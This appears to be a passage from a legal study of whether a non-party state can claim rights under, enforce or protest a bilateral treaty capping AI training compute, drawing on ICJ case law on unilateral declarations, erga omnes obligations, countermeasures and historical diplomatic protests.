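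The judges described France's statements as made "erga omnes", meaning here that France addressed them to everyone. Even a promise about something minor can be erga omnes in this sense.

Australia gained less from the outcome than the reasoning suggests. According to the summary *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*, the Court held by nine votes to six that the claim no longer had any object. Australia received no ruling on whether the tests were lawful and was left with a promise that its own attorney-general had said did not exist. Federico de Castro, one of the dissenting judges, saw no sign that France had meant to bind itself to the whole world as firmly as it would by treaty. The criticism has some force, because the Court called for a restrictive reading and then based a permanent obligation on two press conferences, a television interview and some diplomatic correspondence. The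 finding also let the Court close an awkward case against a government that had refused to appear.

New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its 1974 case against France in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. The judges had given a parallel ruling in that case. The Court refused because its earlier judgment, like the French promise, had concerned only atmospheric tests. A state that relies on another state's declaration can hold it only to what the words cover, even if the danger continues in another form.

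### When a declaration binds

The International Law Commission tried for about ten years to turn the ruling into general rules. Not all governments welcomed the work, and a United Nations document from the drafting records the objection that states should be able to make statements without worrying that they might be accepting legal commitments. After nine reports from its special rapporteur, the International Law Commission (2006) conceded that the value and the difficulties of the topic had become apparent. It settled for ten short principles with a commentary, which have persuasive weight but are not a treaty.

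Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a declaration binds a state only if the speaker has authority to bind it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always have this authority. Other officials may have it within their own field, so a technology minister could perhaps commit a state on AI. A state may not be able to escape a commitment by showing that the speaker lacked authority under domestic law. In 1952 the Colombian foreign minister recognised Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands in a diplomatic note. The note was later set aside under Colombian law because he had lacked the power to send it, but Colombia did not contest the commitment internationally.

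The declaration must also be public if outsiders are to rely on it. A state can commit itself privately to one other government, but then only that government is likely to have a claim. Egypt, by contrast, addressed its 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal to the entire international community and not only to the parties to the 1888 convention on the canal, according to the Commission's commentary. It also described the declaration as an international instrument and registered it with the United Nations, which left little doubt that it meant the declaration seriously.

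The terms must be clear and specific, and if their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails. Above all, the state must intend to be bound. Since governments rarely say so outright, the Commission looks at the content of the declaration, the circumstances and the reactions of other states. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, gave assurances at the Conference on Disarmament to states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission thought the wording justified their doubts. The example is discouraging for C because the assurances were formal statements by powerful governments about a catastrophic risk, addressed to the countries that had asked for protection.

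A state may revoke a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. The Commission names three considerations: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far those to whom the obligation is owed have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. For an AI pledge, circumstances could change quickly. If better training methods made dangerous models possible with far less computing power, a government could argue that its cap of 10^27 operations no longer served any purpose. C would have a stronger case against revocation if it had relied on the promise, for example by opening its public services to A's models.

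The *Frontier Dispute* case of 1986, between Burkina Faso and Mali, limits this considerably. An African commission had been mediating their border dispute. In a 1975 interview with a news agency, Mali's president, Moussa Traoré, said his government would comply even if the commission put the frontier through Bamako, his own capital. Burkina Faso argued that this statement bound Mali to the commission's findings. Traoré had full authority, the statement was public, and its meaning seemed plain enough.

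A five-judge chamber of the ICJ nevertheless held that Mali had not bound itself. As the Commission's commentary notes, the chamber stressed that "it all depends on the intention of the State in question". The chamber explained that France could hardly have negotiated an agreement with Australia in 1974 without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so a unilateral declaration was the natural way for it to commit itself. Mali and Burkina Faso, however, could have made an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's findings, but had not. The chamber also said that judges should be especially careful with a declaration that has no particular addressee.

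This makes it harder to argue that a speaker meant a political statement to create a treaty-like duty, especially when signing a treaty would have been easy. The same difficulty arises when governments meet at AI summits and choose to issue declarations. The chamber's caution about statements with no particular addressee is also hard to reconcile with *Nuclear Tests*, where the judges treated the worldwide audience as a reason to find a binding promise.

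Later claimants have mostly failed. The Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to bring Rwanda before the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, relying partly on a statement by Rwanda's justice minister. She had told a UN human rights body that Rwanda would soon withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. In its February 2006 ruling, the Court did not rule out that a justice minister could bind her country, but it treated her words as a general statement of intent because she had named neither the convention nor a date.

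The best-known ruling since the principles appeared is *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), which the article *Interpretation of Unilateral Acts in International Law* cites as a recent use of the doctrine. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war. It argued that Chile now had a duty to negotiate access to the sea because Chilean officials had since said so often that they were willing to discuss it. The Court found that Chile had expressed willingness but had not undertaken an obligation, and that repeating the statements did not create one.

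The same article gives a more favourable example from 2014, when Eleanor Sharpston, an adviser to the European Union's Court of Justice, relied on the doctrine to explain why a declaration granting Venezuelan boats access to EU fishing waters was binding. The judges reached a similar result on different grounds, treating the declaration as an offer that Venezuela had accepted. Courts also tend to take promises made during litigation seriously. In 2014 Australia gave the ICJ a written undertaking about documents it had seized from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, and the Court said it would presume that Australia would keep the undertaking in good faith. But no applicant has since obtained a ruling like the one in 1974, when the ICJ found that a series of public remarks amounted to a promise to the whole world.

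### What C can claim, and under what wording

Under the treaty that A and B actually signed, C probably holds no right. Each party agreed to report serious incidents "to the other", which makes the other party the beneficiary and excludes C. The cap names no beneficiary, and a court would not lightly presume that the parties meant to give the rest of the world a right under it. C could argue, as Sweden did, that the treaty is a settlement in the general interest. It would need evidence from the negotiations that A and B meant to regulate a common danger, and even then it would rely on a doctrine that the Vienna Convention leaves out.

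The position on reporting would be different if A and B had agreed to notify each other "and any other state that the incident may affect". C could then belong to the group they meant to benefit, and its assent would be presumed. By staying silent, A would breach a duty owed to C itself, so C could claim as an injured state without depending on B. C would still have to show that the incident might have affected it, and it would need A's consent to take the claim to court.

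The cap needs different wording, because there is nothing to deliver to C. A clause in which the parties "undertake towards all states" to keep training runs below 10^27 operations would probably be enough to give C a right. A preamble stating that they act "in the interest of humanity" probably gives no one a claim, since it only explains why they made the treaty, but it could still help C with the Åland argument. To protect either right from a later amendment, A and B would have to add that they may not withdraw it without the consent of the states that benefit. They could instead write that the treaty creates no rights for non-parties, which would defeat a claim under Article 36 and very probably the Åland argument too.

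C might have a stronger claim under a declaration than under the treaty. Suppose A's president told the UN General Assembly that A undertook towards all states to allow no training run above 10^27 operations on its territory. She would have the authority to bind A, her statement would be public and precise, and the word "undertook" would be good evidence that she intended to bind it. C could then demand that A keep its word, whether or not B cared. If she said only that it was A's policy to stay below the cap, C's claim would be little stronger than Bolivia's was against Chile.

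## The view that some obligations are owed to every state

So far, C's claim has depended on what A promised and to whom. But A may also owe certain duties to every state because of what those duties protect, even if it never promised C anything. These duties are obligations erga omnes in a stronger sense than France's 1974 promise, which was called erga omnes only because France addressed it to the whole world.

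### An aside in a shareholders' case

The idea entered the case law in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian electricity company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. The ICJ dismissed the case because the right to claim belonged to Canada, the company's home state. In passing, the judges contrasted the treatment of foreign investors, which concerns only the investors' own state, with duties that a state owes to the international community as a whole. They wrote that, in view of "the importance of the rights involved", all states have a legal interest in protecting them. Their examples of such duties were the bans on aggression and genocide, and respect for the basic rights of the person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

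Nobody had accused Spain of any of these things, so the passage was an aside. A legal interest is also not obviously the same as a right to sue. Later in the judgment, the Court remarked that the worldwide human rights treaties did not let a state protect victims regardless of their nationality. Asada records the view that the 1970 passage did not deal with standing. Chen (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, points out that the Court did not connect such obligations with standing until 2012.

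Article 48 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility lets uninjured states make a claim but gives them fewer remedies than injured states. Paragraph 1(a) covers duties owed to a group of states, and paragraph 1(b) covers duties owed to all states. A 1996 draft had gone further and treated every state as injured whenever another state committed an "international crime". James Crawford, who led the last stage of the work, later conceded that Article 48 rested more on principle than on established practice.

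Article 48(2) lets an uninjured state claim an end to the breach and reparation for those harmed. The claim to reparation is less secure, because the Commission describes it in its own commentary as partly a development of the law. Nobody has settled what a claimant should do with compensation won on someone else's behalf, though the obvious answer is to pass it on to them. In a July 2026 statement to the Commission, its member Oyarzabal (2026) still listed compensation for breaches of this kind among the matters that raise separate questions.

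### Claims by parties that suffered no injury

The Court first upheld a claim of this kind in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom survivors accused of mass torture, was living in Senegal. The UN Convention against Torture requires a party that finds a suspect on its territory to inquire immediately and either prosecute or extradite him. Belgium complained that Senegal had done neither. Senegal answered that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes.

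The Court held that all parties to the Convention share an interest in preventing torture and in denying torturers impunity, so each party owes these duties to all the others, and any of them may demand performance. The Court called these obligations erga omnes partes, "towards all the parties". It added that if a claimant needed a special interest, in many cases no state could bring a claim. Governments often torture their own citizens, which injures no other state.

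*The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) tested the rule in a case where another state had a special interest. The Gambia, a small West African country, accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled to neighbouring Bangladesh. Myanmar argued that only a specially affected state could sue, and that Bangladesh, the obvious candidate, had excluded the Court's jurisdiction when it joined the Genocide Convention. The Court replied that The Gambia's right did not depend on Bangladesh's position. It also rejected Myanmar's distinction between a right to invoke responsibility and a right to bring a case, since bringing a case is one way of invoking responsibility.

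Chen concludes that an uninjured party may have standing even if an injured state chooses not to sue. If this is right, B's silence would not stop the other members of a larger AI treaty from suing. Asada treats parts of the question as open, such as whether others may still claim after the injured state has waived its claim or received a satisfactory remedy.

### Parties and everyone else

Belgium and The Gambia had joined the treaties they invoked. So had Canada and the Netherlands, which sued Syria over torture in 2023, and South Africa, which sued Israel under the Genocide Convention the same year. An obligation erga omnes partes is owed only to the other parties to a treaty, so C, as a non-party, gains nothing directly from such cases, even if they succeed. Suppose thirty states joined the treaty between A and B, and the cap was an obligation of this kind. A distant member with no AI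 industry could demand that A respect the cap, but C could not, even if the data centre stood a few kilometres from C's border.

C's claim must rest on a duty that A owes to all states under customary law, which does not depend on joining a treaty. Article 48(1)(b) had always provided for such claims, but the ICJ first confirmed them in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it carries great weight as a statement of the law.

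In paragraph 440, the Court found that states' customary duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, particularly the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, are owed to everyone. It classed the duties under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement as obligations erga omnes partes. It therefore concluded in paragraph 442 that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach of the customary duties, but only a party may do so for a breach of the treaties. Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, calls this a significant departure from the Court's earlier cases, which had all concerned treaties.

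The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so it can no longer demand that China meet its obligations under that agreement. Either country can still accuse the other of breaching the customary duty to prevent harm. The International Court of Justice found that the two climate treaties benefit the whole international community, but it limited claims under them to the parties. Mondaq's professional summary, *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, blurs the distinction between treaty and customary duties by describing the treaty duties as owed to the international community as a whole, which would let non-parties enforce them.

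One international body has relaxed the requirement of treaty relations. Palestine complained about Israel to the UN committee that supervises the convention against racial discrimination. Israel replied that the convention did not apply between the two because it had objected to Palestine's accession. The UN's legal office had advised that the missing treaty relations could be an obstacle, but the committee accepted the complaint, partly because it regarded the convention's core duties as erga omnes. The decision does not go far enough to help C, because Palestine, unlike C, had joined the treaty.

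### How a court recognises such a duty

The ICJ has given three reasons for placing a duty in this category, without explaining how they fit together. It usually cites a common interest first, which in treaty cases it finds in the treaty's object and purpose. In the climate opinion, it relied on preambles that call climate change a common concern of humankind. It has also pointed to the importance of the rights at stake, as in *Barcelona Traction*. In the torture and genocide cases, it noted that without a general right to bring claims, there might be nobody to enforce the duty.

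Which duties are owed to every state depends on which of these tests is necessary. Requiring only a shared interest would admit a very wide range of duties, because governments rarely negotiate a treaty with many members without one. Requiring importance would narrow the range, but judges have no agreed scale for it. The enforcement gap test would favour duties whose breach harms no particular state, as when a dangerous training run causes no accident.

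Urs argues that the climate opinion relied on common interest alone. She criticises the Court for dealing with the matter in five short paragraphs, and borrows a phrase from Serge Sur, a dissenting judge in the Habré case, who compared the majority's reasoning to a rabbit from a magician's hat. For the customary duties, the Court's only authority was a Commission commentary stating that certain rules on common spaces "may" produce obligations owed to every state. That commentary cited a 2011 opinion of the law of the sea tribunal, which concerned the high seas and the deep seabed. In 2018 the Commission's members had disagreed about whether the duty to protect the atmosphere was owed to every state.

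Chen reads the opinion more favourably. She thinks the Court took the importance of the rights into account, because it repeated the statement in *Barcelona Traction* that such duties are by their nature the concern of all states. She also argues that filling the enforcement gap is a useful effect of allowing these claims, not a requirement for bringing them. If it were a requirement, The Gambia might have lost as soon as Myanmar pointed to Bangladesh. Her reading makes the cases more consistent, but she has to infer a step that the Court did not state, and governments would still have little guidance on whether they can bring a claim.

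The opinion is also unclear about how much of a treaty qualifies. Paragraph 440 refers to the obligations under the climate treaties without distinction, while paragraph 441 mentions only "the main mitigation obligations". Chen suggests that "main" may be an emerging test. Claus Kress, a judge in the Myanmar case, had proposed a similar distinction between duties central to a treaty's common purpose and those on its margins. In a large AI treaty, the cap would almost certainly be central. The 72-hour reporting rule is less clearly central, and some commentators would exclude reporting duties generally. But without reports, the other parties might never learn that someone had broken the cap, so the treaty's drafters would do well to state that every party may enforce both rules.

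C does not have to show that a duty is peremptory, meaning that states may not agree to set it aside. According to the Commission's work, every peremptory norm creates obligations owed to all. But it is widely thought that an obligation can be owed to all without being peremptory. Rules on shared spaces, for example, can be owed to everyone without having the same rank as the ban on genocide.

The tests determine only to whom a state owes an existing duty, so C must first identify a customary rule that A has broken. A shared interest in keeping powerful models under control is not enough, even if governments affirm it at every summit. Courts have recognised obligations towards all in the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination and torture, in the right of peoples to self-determination, and in parts of humanitarian and human rights law. No court has ruled that a limit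 on computing power is customary law. The climate opinion is promising for C mainly because it mentions the duty to prevent harm across borders, although in the context of emissions.

### A breach that injures every party

A cap on training runs works more like an arms limit than like the ban on torture. Each party restrains its companies because the others do the same, so one large breach can remove everyone's reason for restraint. By contrast, Senegal's failure to prosecute Habré gave Belgium no reason to tolerate torturers itself.

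Article 42(b)(ii) of the Articles on State Responsibility covers duties of this kind, which lawyers call interdependent. If one state's breach fundamentally changes the situation in which all the states owed the duty decide whether to keep performing it themselves, each of them counts as injured. The standard example is a disarmament treaty.

This status matters mainly because it can allow a state to take countermeasures. In the two-state treaty, the article adds nothing, since B is injured anyway. In a treaty with thirty members, the article could make the other twenty-nine injured states at once, even if the model never reached any of them.

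A minor breach, such as a run one per cent above the cap or an incident report that arrives a day late, would hardly change anyone's position. A concealed run at three times the cap by a leading developer might, since the other parties would have to assume that they had fallen behind while complying. The treaty could remove much of the doubt by stating which breaches release the other parties from their own limits.

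The Commission did not clearly separate the two articles, and its commentary uses treaties on nuclear-free zones to illustrate both. Asada reports that some commentators consider this an error, while others, including Asada in earlier work, think a disarmament duty can be interdependent and also protect a common interest. Urs regrets that the climate opinion did not mention Article 42(b)(ii), because she thinks some breaches of duties to protect the atmosphere or the high seas could injure every state.

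A good description of the cap therefore does not help C, because A does not owe the cap to C and C has accepted no limit of its own that A's breach could make pointless. The article also covers duties owed to the international community as a whole, so C's position would change if a worldwide customary limit on training runs emerged. The limit would bind C too, and a grave breach by A could injure C along with everyone else.

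### Judge Xue's objections

Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge at the ICJ, has been the most persistent critic of claims by uninjured states. In both the Habré and Rohingya cases, she argued that the treaties' drafters never intended to allow such claims. The Genocide Convention dates from 1948, more than twenty years before the Court introduced the term erga omnes, so its drafters could hardly have planned for that doctrine. The majority relied instead on the Convention's purpose, which is to protect groups whose own government may be attacking them. That is a reasonable way to interpret a treaty, but it does not carry over easily to custom, which has no text to interpret. Urs makes a related criticism of the climate opinion, which in her view extended standing from treaties to custom by analogy.

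Judge Xue also pointed out that states may join the torture and genocide conventions while refusing the Court's jurisdiction over disputes. She inferred that the parties had not accepted a universal right to sue. Asada thinks *East Timor* already answers her argument, because it separates the character of a duty from consent to a court's jurisdiction. A state that refuses jurisdiction avoids a judgment, but it still owes the duty to the same states, which can use diplomacy to demand that it comply.

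She warned in 2022 that judges could find such a common interest in many other treaties, including those on disarmament and the environment. Her warning proved right about the environment three years later, with the climate opinion. An outsider to an AI agreement may welcome the trend, but Urs expects it to make governments more reluctant to accept the Court's jurisdiction in environmental disputes. Governments could become similarly reluctant in disputes over AI.

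Her last worry is that a state may enforce obligations selectively, pursuing its rivals and excusing its friends. This concern is serious for AI because the states most able to detect a breach are often competitors of the state that committed it. A court can test the evidence whatever the claimant's motives, so the danger is greater when states press their claims outside court. Despite these worries, Judge Xue accepted South Africa's standing in the Gaza proceedings because she thought the international community's interest in protecting the Palestinians was beyond serious dispute.

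### Finding a court

The ICJ has said repeatedly since *East Timor*, most recently in *Azerbaijan v. Armenia* in 2024, that the importance of an obligation does not give the Court jurisdiction. This rule limits outsiders more than parties, because parties such as Belgium and The Gambia could use dispute clauses in the treaties they invoked, and customary law has no such clause. Belgium also accused Senegal of breaching customary law, but the Court declined to hear that claim because the two states had not been in dispute about it when Belgium sued. C would normally need A to have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general. Well under half of all states have done so, and neither the United States nor China has.

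The Marshall Islands met both obstacles when it tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the Court in April 2014. The United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Pacific country between 1946 and 1958. The Marshall Islands accused the nine states of failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith, as Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. The other six did not consent, so the Court never took up the cases against them.

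India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands, which was a party, claimed that the duty to negotiate had also become part of customary law and was owed by each state to all others. C would have to make the same argument as a non-party claiming against parties. In the British case, as Asada notes, the Marshall Islands claimed both as an injured state under Article 42 and as an uninjured one under Article 48.

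In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without reaching these questions. It held that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the respondents could not have known that the Marshall Islands positively opposed their conduct. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had said at a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this statement too general because it did not specify what any particular state had done wrong. The judges voted nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. They split eight to eight in the case against the United Kingdom, and the president's casting vote decided it.

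The dissenters fairly complained that the majority was being formalistic, since the disagreement was obvious once the cases had begun. Even so, given the ruling, a government in C's position should write to A before going to court, identify the training run and the duty it believes A has broken, and leave time for an answer.

C might also try to join a case that B had brought against A. Under Article 62 of the Court's Statute, a state may ask to intervene if the decision could affect its legal interests. The Court has granted such requests in only three cases, and it has never let the intervening state join as a full party. It has not decided whether the interest that all states share in an obligation erga omnes is enough to intervene. Nicaragua relied on such an interest when it asked in 2024 to join South Africa's case against Israel, but it withdrew the request in April 2025.

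### Countermeasures by uninjured states

A state with no court to hear its claim may want to apply pressure itself. Article 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" against the wrongdoer. The International Law Commission chose the word "lawful" carefully to accommodate both sides of a dispute over whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Supporters can count countermeasures as lawful, while opponents can limit the phrase to retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that are legal anyway. In its 2001 commentary, the Commission left the question to future practice.

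There was some state practice even then. In 1998, during the repression in Kosovo, Britain banned flights by Yugoslavia's national airline without giving the year's notice that an aviation treaty required. It argued that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record.

By far the largest example followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and others froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. Many lawyers think the freeze would have been unlawful if it were not excused as a countermeasure, because international law protects a foreign central bank's property. Others think this protection applies only to court proceedings, in which case the freeze needed no excuse. Governments mostly spoke of sanctions and seldom gave a legal theory,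 which makes their conduct weaker evidence of a new rule. They were also more cautious about going beyond a freeze. In December 2025 EU leaders could not agree to use the assets to back a loan to Ukraine, partly because Belgium, where most of the assets in the EU are held, feared the legal and financial risk. They borrowed the money on the markets instead.

Statements about cyber operations are closer to the AI case. France rejected countermeasures on another state's behalf in 2019, and Canada said in 2022 that there was too little state practice to conclude that they were permitted. Poland accepted in December 2022 that a state may take countermeasures in the general interest. Costa Rica and Ireland took similar positions in 2023, though Ireland limited them to certain circumstances. These statements are too few and too divided to establish a customary rule, but more governments openly support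 the idea now than in 2001.

The Ukrainian example gives C little support. It concerned a war of aggression, which nearly everyone agrees breaches a duty owed to every state, and Ukraine had asked for help. If C suspended a treaty with A over an undeclared training run, it would have to defend a disputed right to take countermeasures and also prove a customary duty that no court has yet recognised for AI. If it failed on either point, the suspension would itself breach the treaty.

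The International Law Commission may clarify which duties states owe to all, but it is unlikely to settle who may take countermeasures. In his 2025 proposal for a study, Asada recommended leaving countermeasures out because practice was controversial and the question increasingly political. On 30 July 2026 the Commission moved the topic from its list of possible future work to its active programme and appointed Asada as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports. Its next session opens on 26 April 2027, according to its page on the *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*. Such studies usually take several years, so governments negotiating over AI soon cannot expect much help from this one.

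### What C may demand of A

C cannot use the doctrine to enforce the cap of 10^27 operations or the 72-hour rule, because A owes both only to B. C can use the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, if that duty applies to AI and A owes it to all states there, as it does for the climate. C would then accuse A of failing to control a dangerous activity. The treaty could still serve as evidence, because A would find it awkward to call a run harmless when it was three times the limit A had agreed to.

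C could demand that A bring the run under control and give assurances for the future. If the model had harmed people in another country, C could also ask A to compensate them. It would not need B's support, and B could not waive C's claim under customary law by amending the treaty.

This also answers part of the consent view's complaint that an outsider benefits from other states' restraint while accepting none itself. A customary duty binds C as well. If C demands that A take care with frontier models, it has to accept the same demand about its own companies from A or any other state.

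## The view that protest needs no legal title

Under the earlier views, C had to identify a duty that A owed to it. On the fourth view, C needs no such duty if it only wants to object. A government may tell another government that it is breaking a promise, and ask it to stop, even if the promise was made only to others. This view gives C no remedy, however, since A has no duty to do what C asks or even to reply.

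### The Commission's paragraph on protest

The usual authority for this view is the second paragraph of the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 42, which covers injured states. The Commission says that a state does not invoke responsibility merely by criticising a breach, calling for compliance, reserving its rights or protesting, and that in general a protesting state does not have to establish any specific title or interest.

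That sentence does not settle the matter for C, because it is qualified. It covers a state that protests against a breach of international law, or that reminds another state of its responsibilities under a treaty or other obligation "by which they are both bound", and the treaty between A and B does not bind C.

The qualification may apply only to reminders. In that case any state could protest against any breach of international law, including a breach of a treaty it has not joined. The grammar allows this reading, but the placing of a few words is weak support for so broad a conclusion. The Commission was explaining which acts its articles cover, so it did not need to decide whether a non-party may protest, and it left that question open.

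C has a better argument, which does not depend on the commentary. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. C therefore needs no rule permitting it to write to A. A would have to find a rule that forbids the letter, and the only serious candidate is the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The many lawyers who think the *Lotus* principle gives states too much freedom worry about conduct such as prosecuting foreigners or building weapons, and hardly anyone thinks a government needs legal authority to express an opinion.

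### The notes on Poland, 1863

In January 1863 an uprising began in Russian-ruled Poland after the authorities tried to conscript young political activists. Britain, France and Austria sent notes of protest to St Petersburg in April. Britain relied on the Treaty of Vienna of 1815, which had attached most of the Duchy of Warsaw to Russia "by its Constitution". The British foreign secretary, Earl Russell, argued in a despatch of 11 August, printed in The London Gazette, that this constitution was the link between Poland and Russia, and that Russia could not keep the territory while repudiating the terms on which it held it.

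In a note of 2 March, Britain claimed a right to express an opinion as a signatory to the treaty, according to Kathleen Geaney's account for the University of Rochester (2013). Russia first answered that it held Poland by right of conquest, not under the treaty, because it had crushed an earlier uprising in 1831. By July its foreign minister, Prince Gortchakoff, had changed his position. As Russell quoted him, he did not dispute that each of the eight powers behind the treaty could interpret it from its own point of view, within the limits of the text. But he rejected a ceasefire and a conference of the eight, and blamed foreign help for prolonging the revolt.

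Gortchakoff's last reply was closer to a sovereignty objection. In *Prince Gortchakoff to Baron Brunnow*, he wrote that the tsar had accepted a duty to look after his subjects, but owed it to God, his conscience and his peoples. The tsar answered to other states only for violations of public law, Gortchakoff argued, and he had committed none. Russell replied in October that the tsar had "special obligations" over Poland, because the instrument that made him king of Poland also contained the rights of the Poles. Russia treated the matter as closed and put down the uprising.

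Gortchakoff's concession covered only the eight signatories, so an outsider cannot rely on it. The closest thing to a test came when France invited the United States, which had no part in the Vienna settlement, to support the notes. Secretary of State William Seward declined in May 1863. In his letter, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The American Doctrine of Nonintervention*, he praised the French emperor's motives but cited a tradition, dating to George Washington, of avoiding "foreign alliances, intervention, and interference".

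Seward gave a reason of policy and did not argue that the United States lacked a right to protest because it had not signed the treaty. The timing explains much of his decision. His government was fighting a rebellion of its own, so it had little reason to encourage joint notes from foreign powers about how to treat rebels, and it was on good terms with Russia. His refusal is weak evidence that outsiders have no right to protest, though it shows that a government could regard even a polite joint appeal as interference.

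The British notes also came close to a threat. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, had told the House of Commons in March that joint action with France would be diplomatic, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. But on 10 April Russell told the Russian ambassador that Britain's intentions were peaceful but that "the state of things might change" if Russia rejected its overture and the insurrection grew. Hansard also records that a member of Parliament quoted this warning to the government in July and asked whether it still stood. Russia took the warning seriously enough to prepare for war.

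Britain never acted on its hint that it might use force. When Napoleon III, the French emperor, proposed a European congress in November 1863, Russell doubted that Russia would free Poland at a congress's request. In a despatch printed in The Gazette, he wrote that a refusal would lead to either "humiliation for Europe" or war. International law at the time did not clearly forbid a hint of force. The United Nations Charter now prohibits threats of force, so C could not lawfully suggest that it might bomb A's data centre.

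### Hay's note on Romania, 1902

John Hay, the American secretary of state, directly addressed the problem of demanding compliance with a treaty his country had not joined. The 1878 Treaty of Berlin, which set the European powers' terms for recognising Romania's independence, barred religious discrimination there in political rights, public office and the professions. Romania avoided this duty by classing most of its Jews as foreigners without a protecting state, though many of their families had lived there for centuries. They could not own farmland or live in rural districts, and employers could hire only one "unprotected alien" for every two Romanians. Tens of thousands left, many for the United States.

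Hay set out the American position in July 1902, in an instruction about a proposed naturalisation treaty with Romania. In August he had copies sent to the governments that had signed the Treaty of Berlin. The text is in Lucien Wolf's *Notes on the Diplomatic History of the Jewish Question*. Hay conceded that the United States "may not authoritatively appeal" to a treaty it had not signed and could not join. He appealed instead to the treaty's principles, "because they are the principles of international law and eternal justice". He also offered the signatories moral support if they chose to act.

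Lawyers who think protest needs no title like to cite this concession, but Hay also claimed a "right of remonstrance" because Romania's policy was driving destitute people to American ports, where they depended on charity. He argued that this injury made the United States an interested party. He would hardly have needed to describe it at such length if he had been sure that any government could protest. Still, he relied on a practical interest and named no duty that Romania owed to the United States. C would also have a practical interest if a dangerous model could reach its networks.

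Britain held that Romania was answerable to the signatories for this part of the treaty, as Hansard (1902) records for 3 July, but it did not use that point against Hay. On 2 September the Foreign Office replied that it shared his concern and would approach the other signatories about a joint representation to Romania. The proposal failed because Russia and Germany refused to take part.

Accounts of the effect on Romania differ. Wolf wrote that Romania hurriedly annulled a new law against Jewish artisans once news of the plan spread. But the American envoy, John Jackson, reported in *Mr. Jackson to Mr. Hay* in March 1903 that as far as he knew, no signatory had acted and nobody had formally given Romania the note. Both may be right, since Romania could have heard of the note informally and withdrawn the law before anyone confronted it. The historian Dumitru Vitcu (2022) adds that Romania's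 political class rejected the American approach and that most European powers did not share it.

Romania eventually answered in September 1903, when its prime minister, Dimitrie Sturdza, told Jackson that his country was no longer under the "tutelage" of the treaty powers and did not recognise their right to intervene. He objected to foreign supervision as such, even by the signatories, and did not single out the United States as an outsider. The Soviet government answered Stimson on the same grounds in 1929.

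### NATO and the missile treaty, 2018

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 2018 the United States had been accusing Russia for several years of testing and deploying a missile, the 9M729, that broke the ban. On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia was in violation and called on it to return to full compliance. Of NATO's 29 members at the time, only the United States was a party to the treaty.

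The other 28 NATO allies declared in their own name that Russia had breached a treaty to which they did not belong, and demanded that it comply. They cited the danger to European security and claimed no right under the treaty. Russia mainly responded by disputing the facts and accusing the United States of a breach, not by challenging the right of non-parties such as Belgium and Norway to object. It said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and it put parts of the system on display in January 2019. President Vladimir Putin complained that nobody had produced any evidence. Russia also said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

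This does not establish that Russia accepted the allies' right to protest, because a government that denies a charge has little need to question who may bring it. The allies also left the legal remedies to the United States, which suspended its obligations in February 2019. Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Supporting an accusation they could not enforce was risky for the allies, who lost the treaty's protection eight months after demanding compliance with it.

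The case is the most useful of the three for AI. An agreement on training runs, like the missile treaty, might have two parties and many more countries within reach of the danger. Those countries would face the same difficulty with evidence as the allies, most of whom relied heavily on American intelligence, although the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation from its own sources. If C protests based on what B has told it, A will probably dismiss C as B's mouthpiece.

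### From Helsinki to Moscow

Unlike the promises in the cases of Poland, Romania and the missile treaty, the Helsinki Final Act was not legally binding on anyone. Thirty-five states signed it on 1 August 1975: the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe, including the Soviet Union. They stated in the text that it could not be registered as a treaty with the United Nations. Its ten principles included respect for human rights and non-intervention in each other's internal affairs.

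When the participants met in Belgrade in 1977 to review progress, the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised the treatment of Soviet dissidents. Soviet delegates called this interference and relied on the principle of non-intervention. Western delegates could answer that the same text describes intervention in terms of armed force, subversion and coercion that subordinates another state's sovereign rights to one's own interest, none of which covers a speech at a conference. The Soviet side also weakened its argument by complaining about unemployment and racial discrimination in the West. Still, it kept any new promise on human rights out of the closing document.

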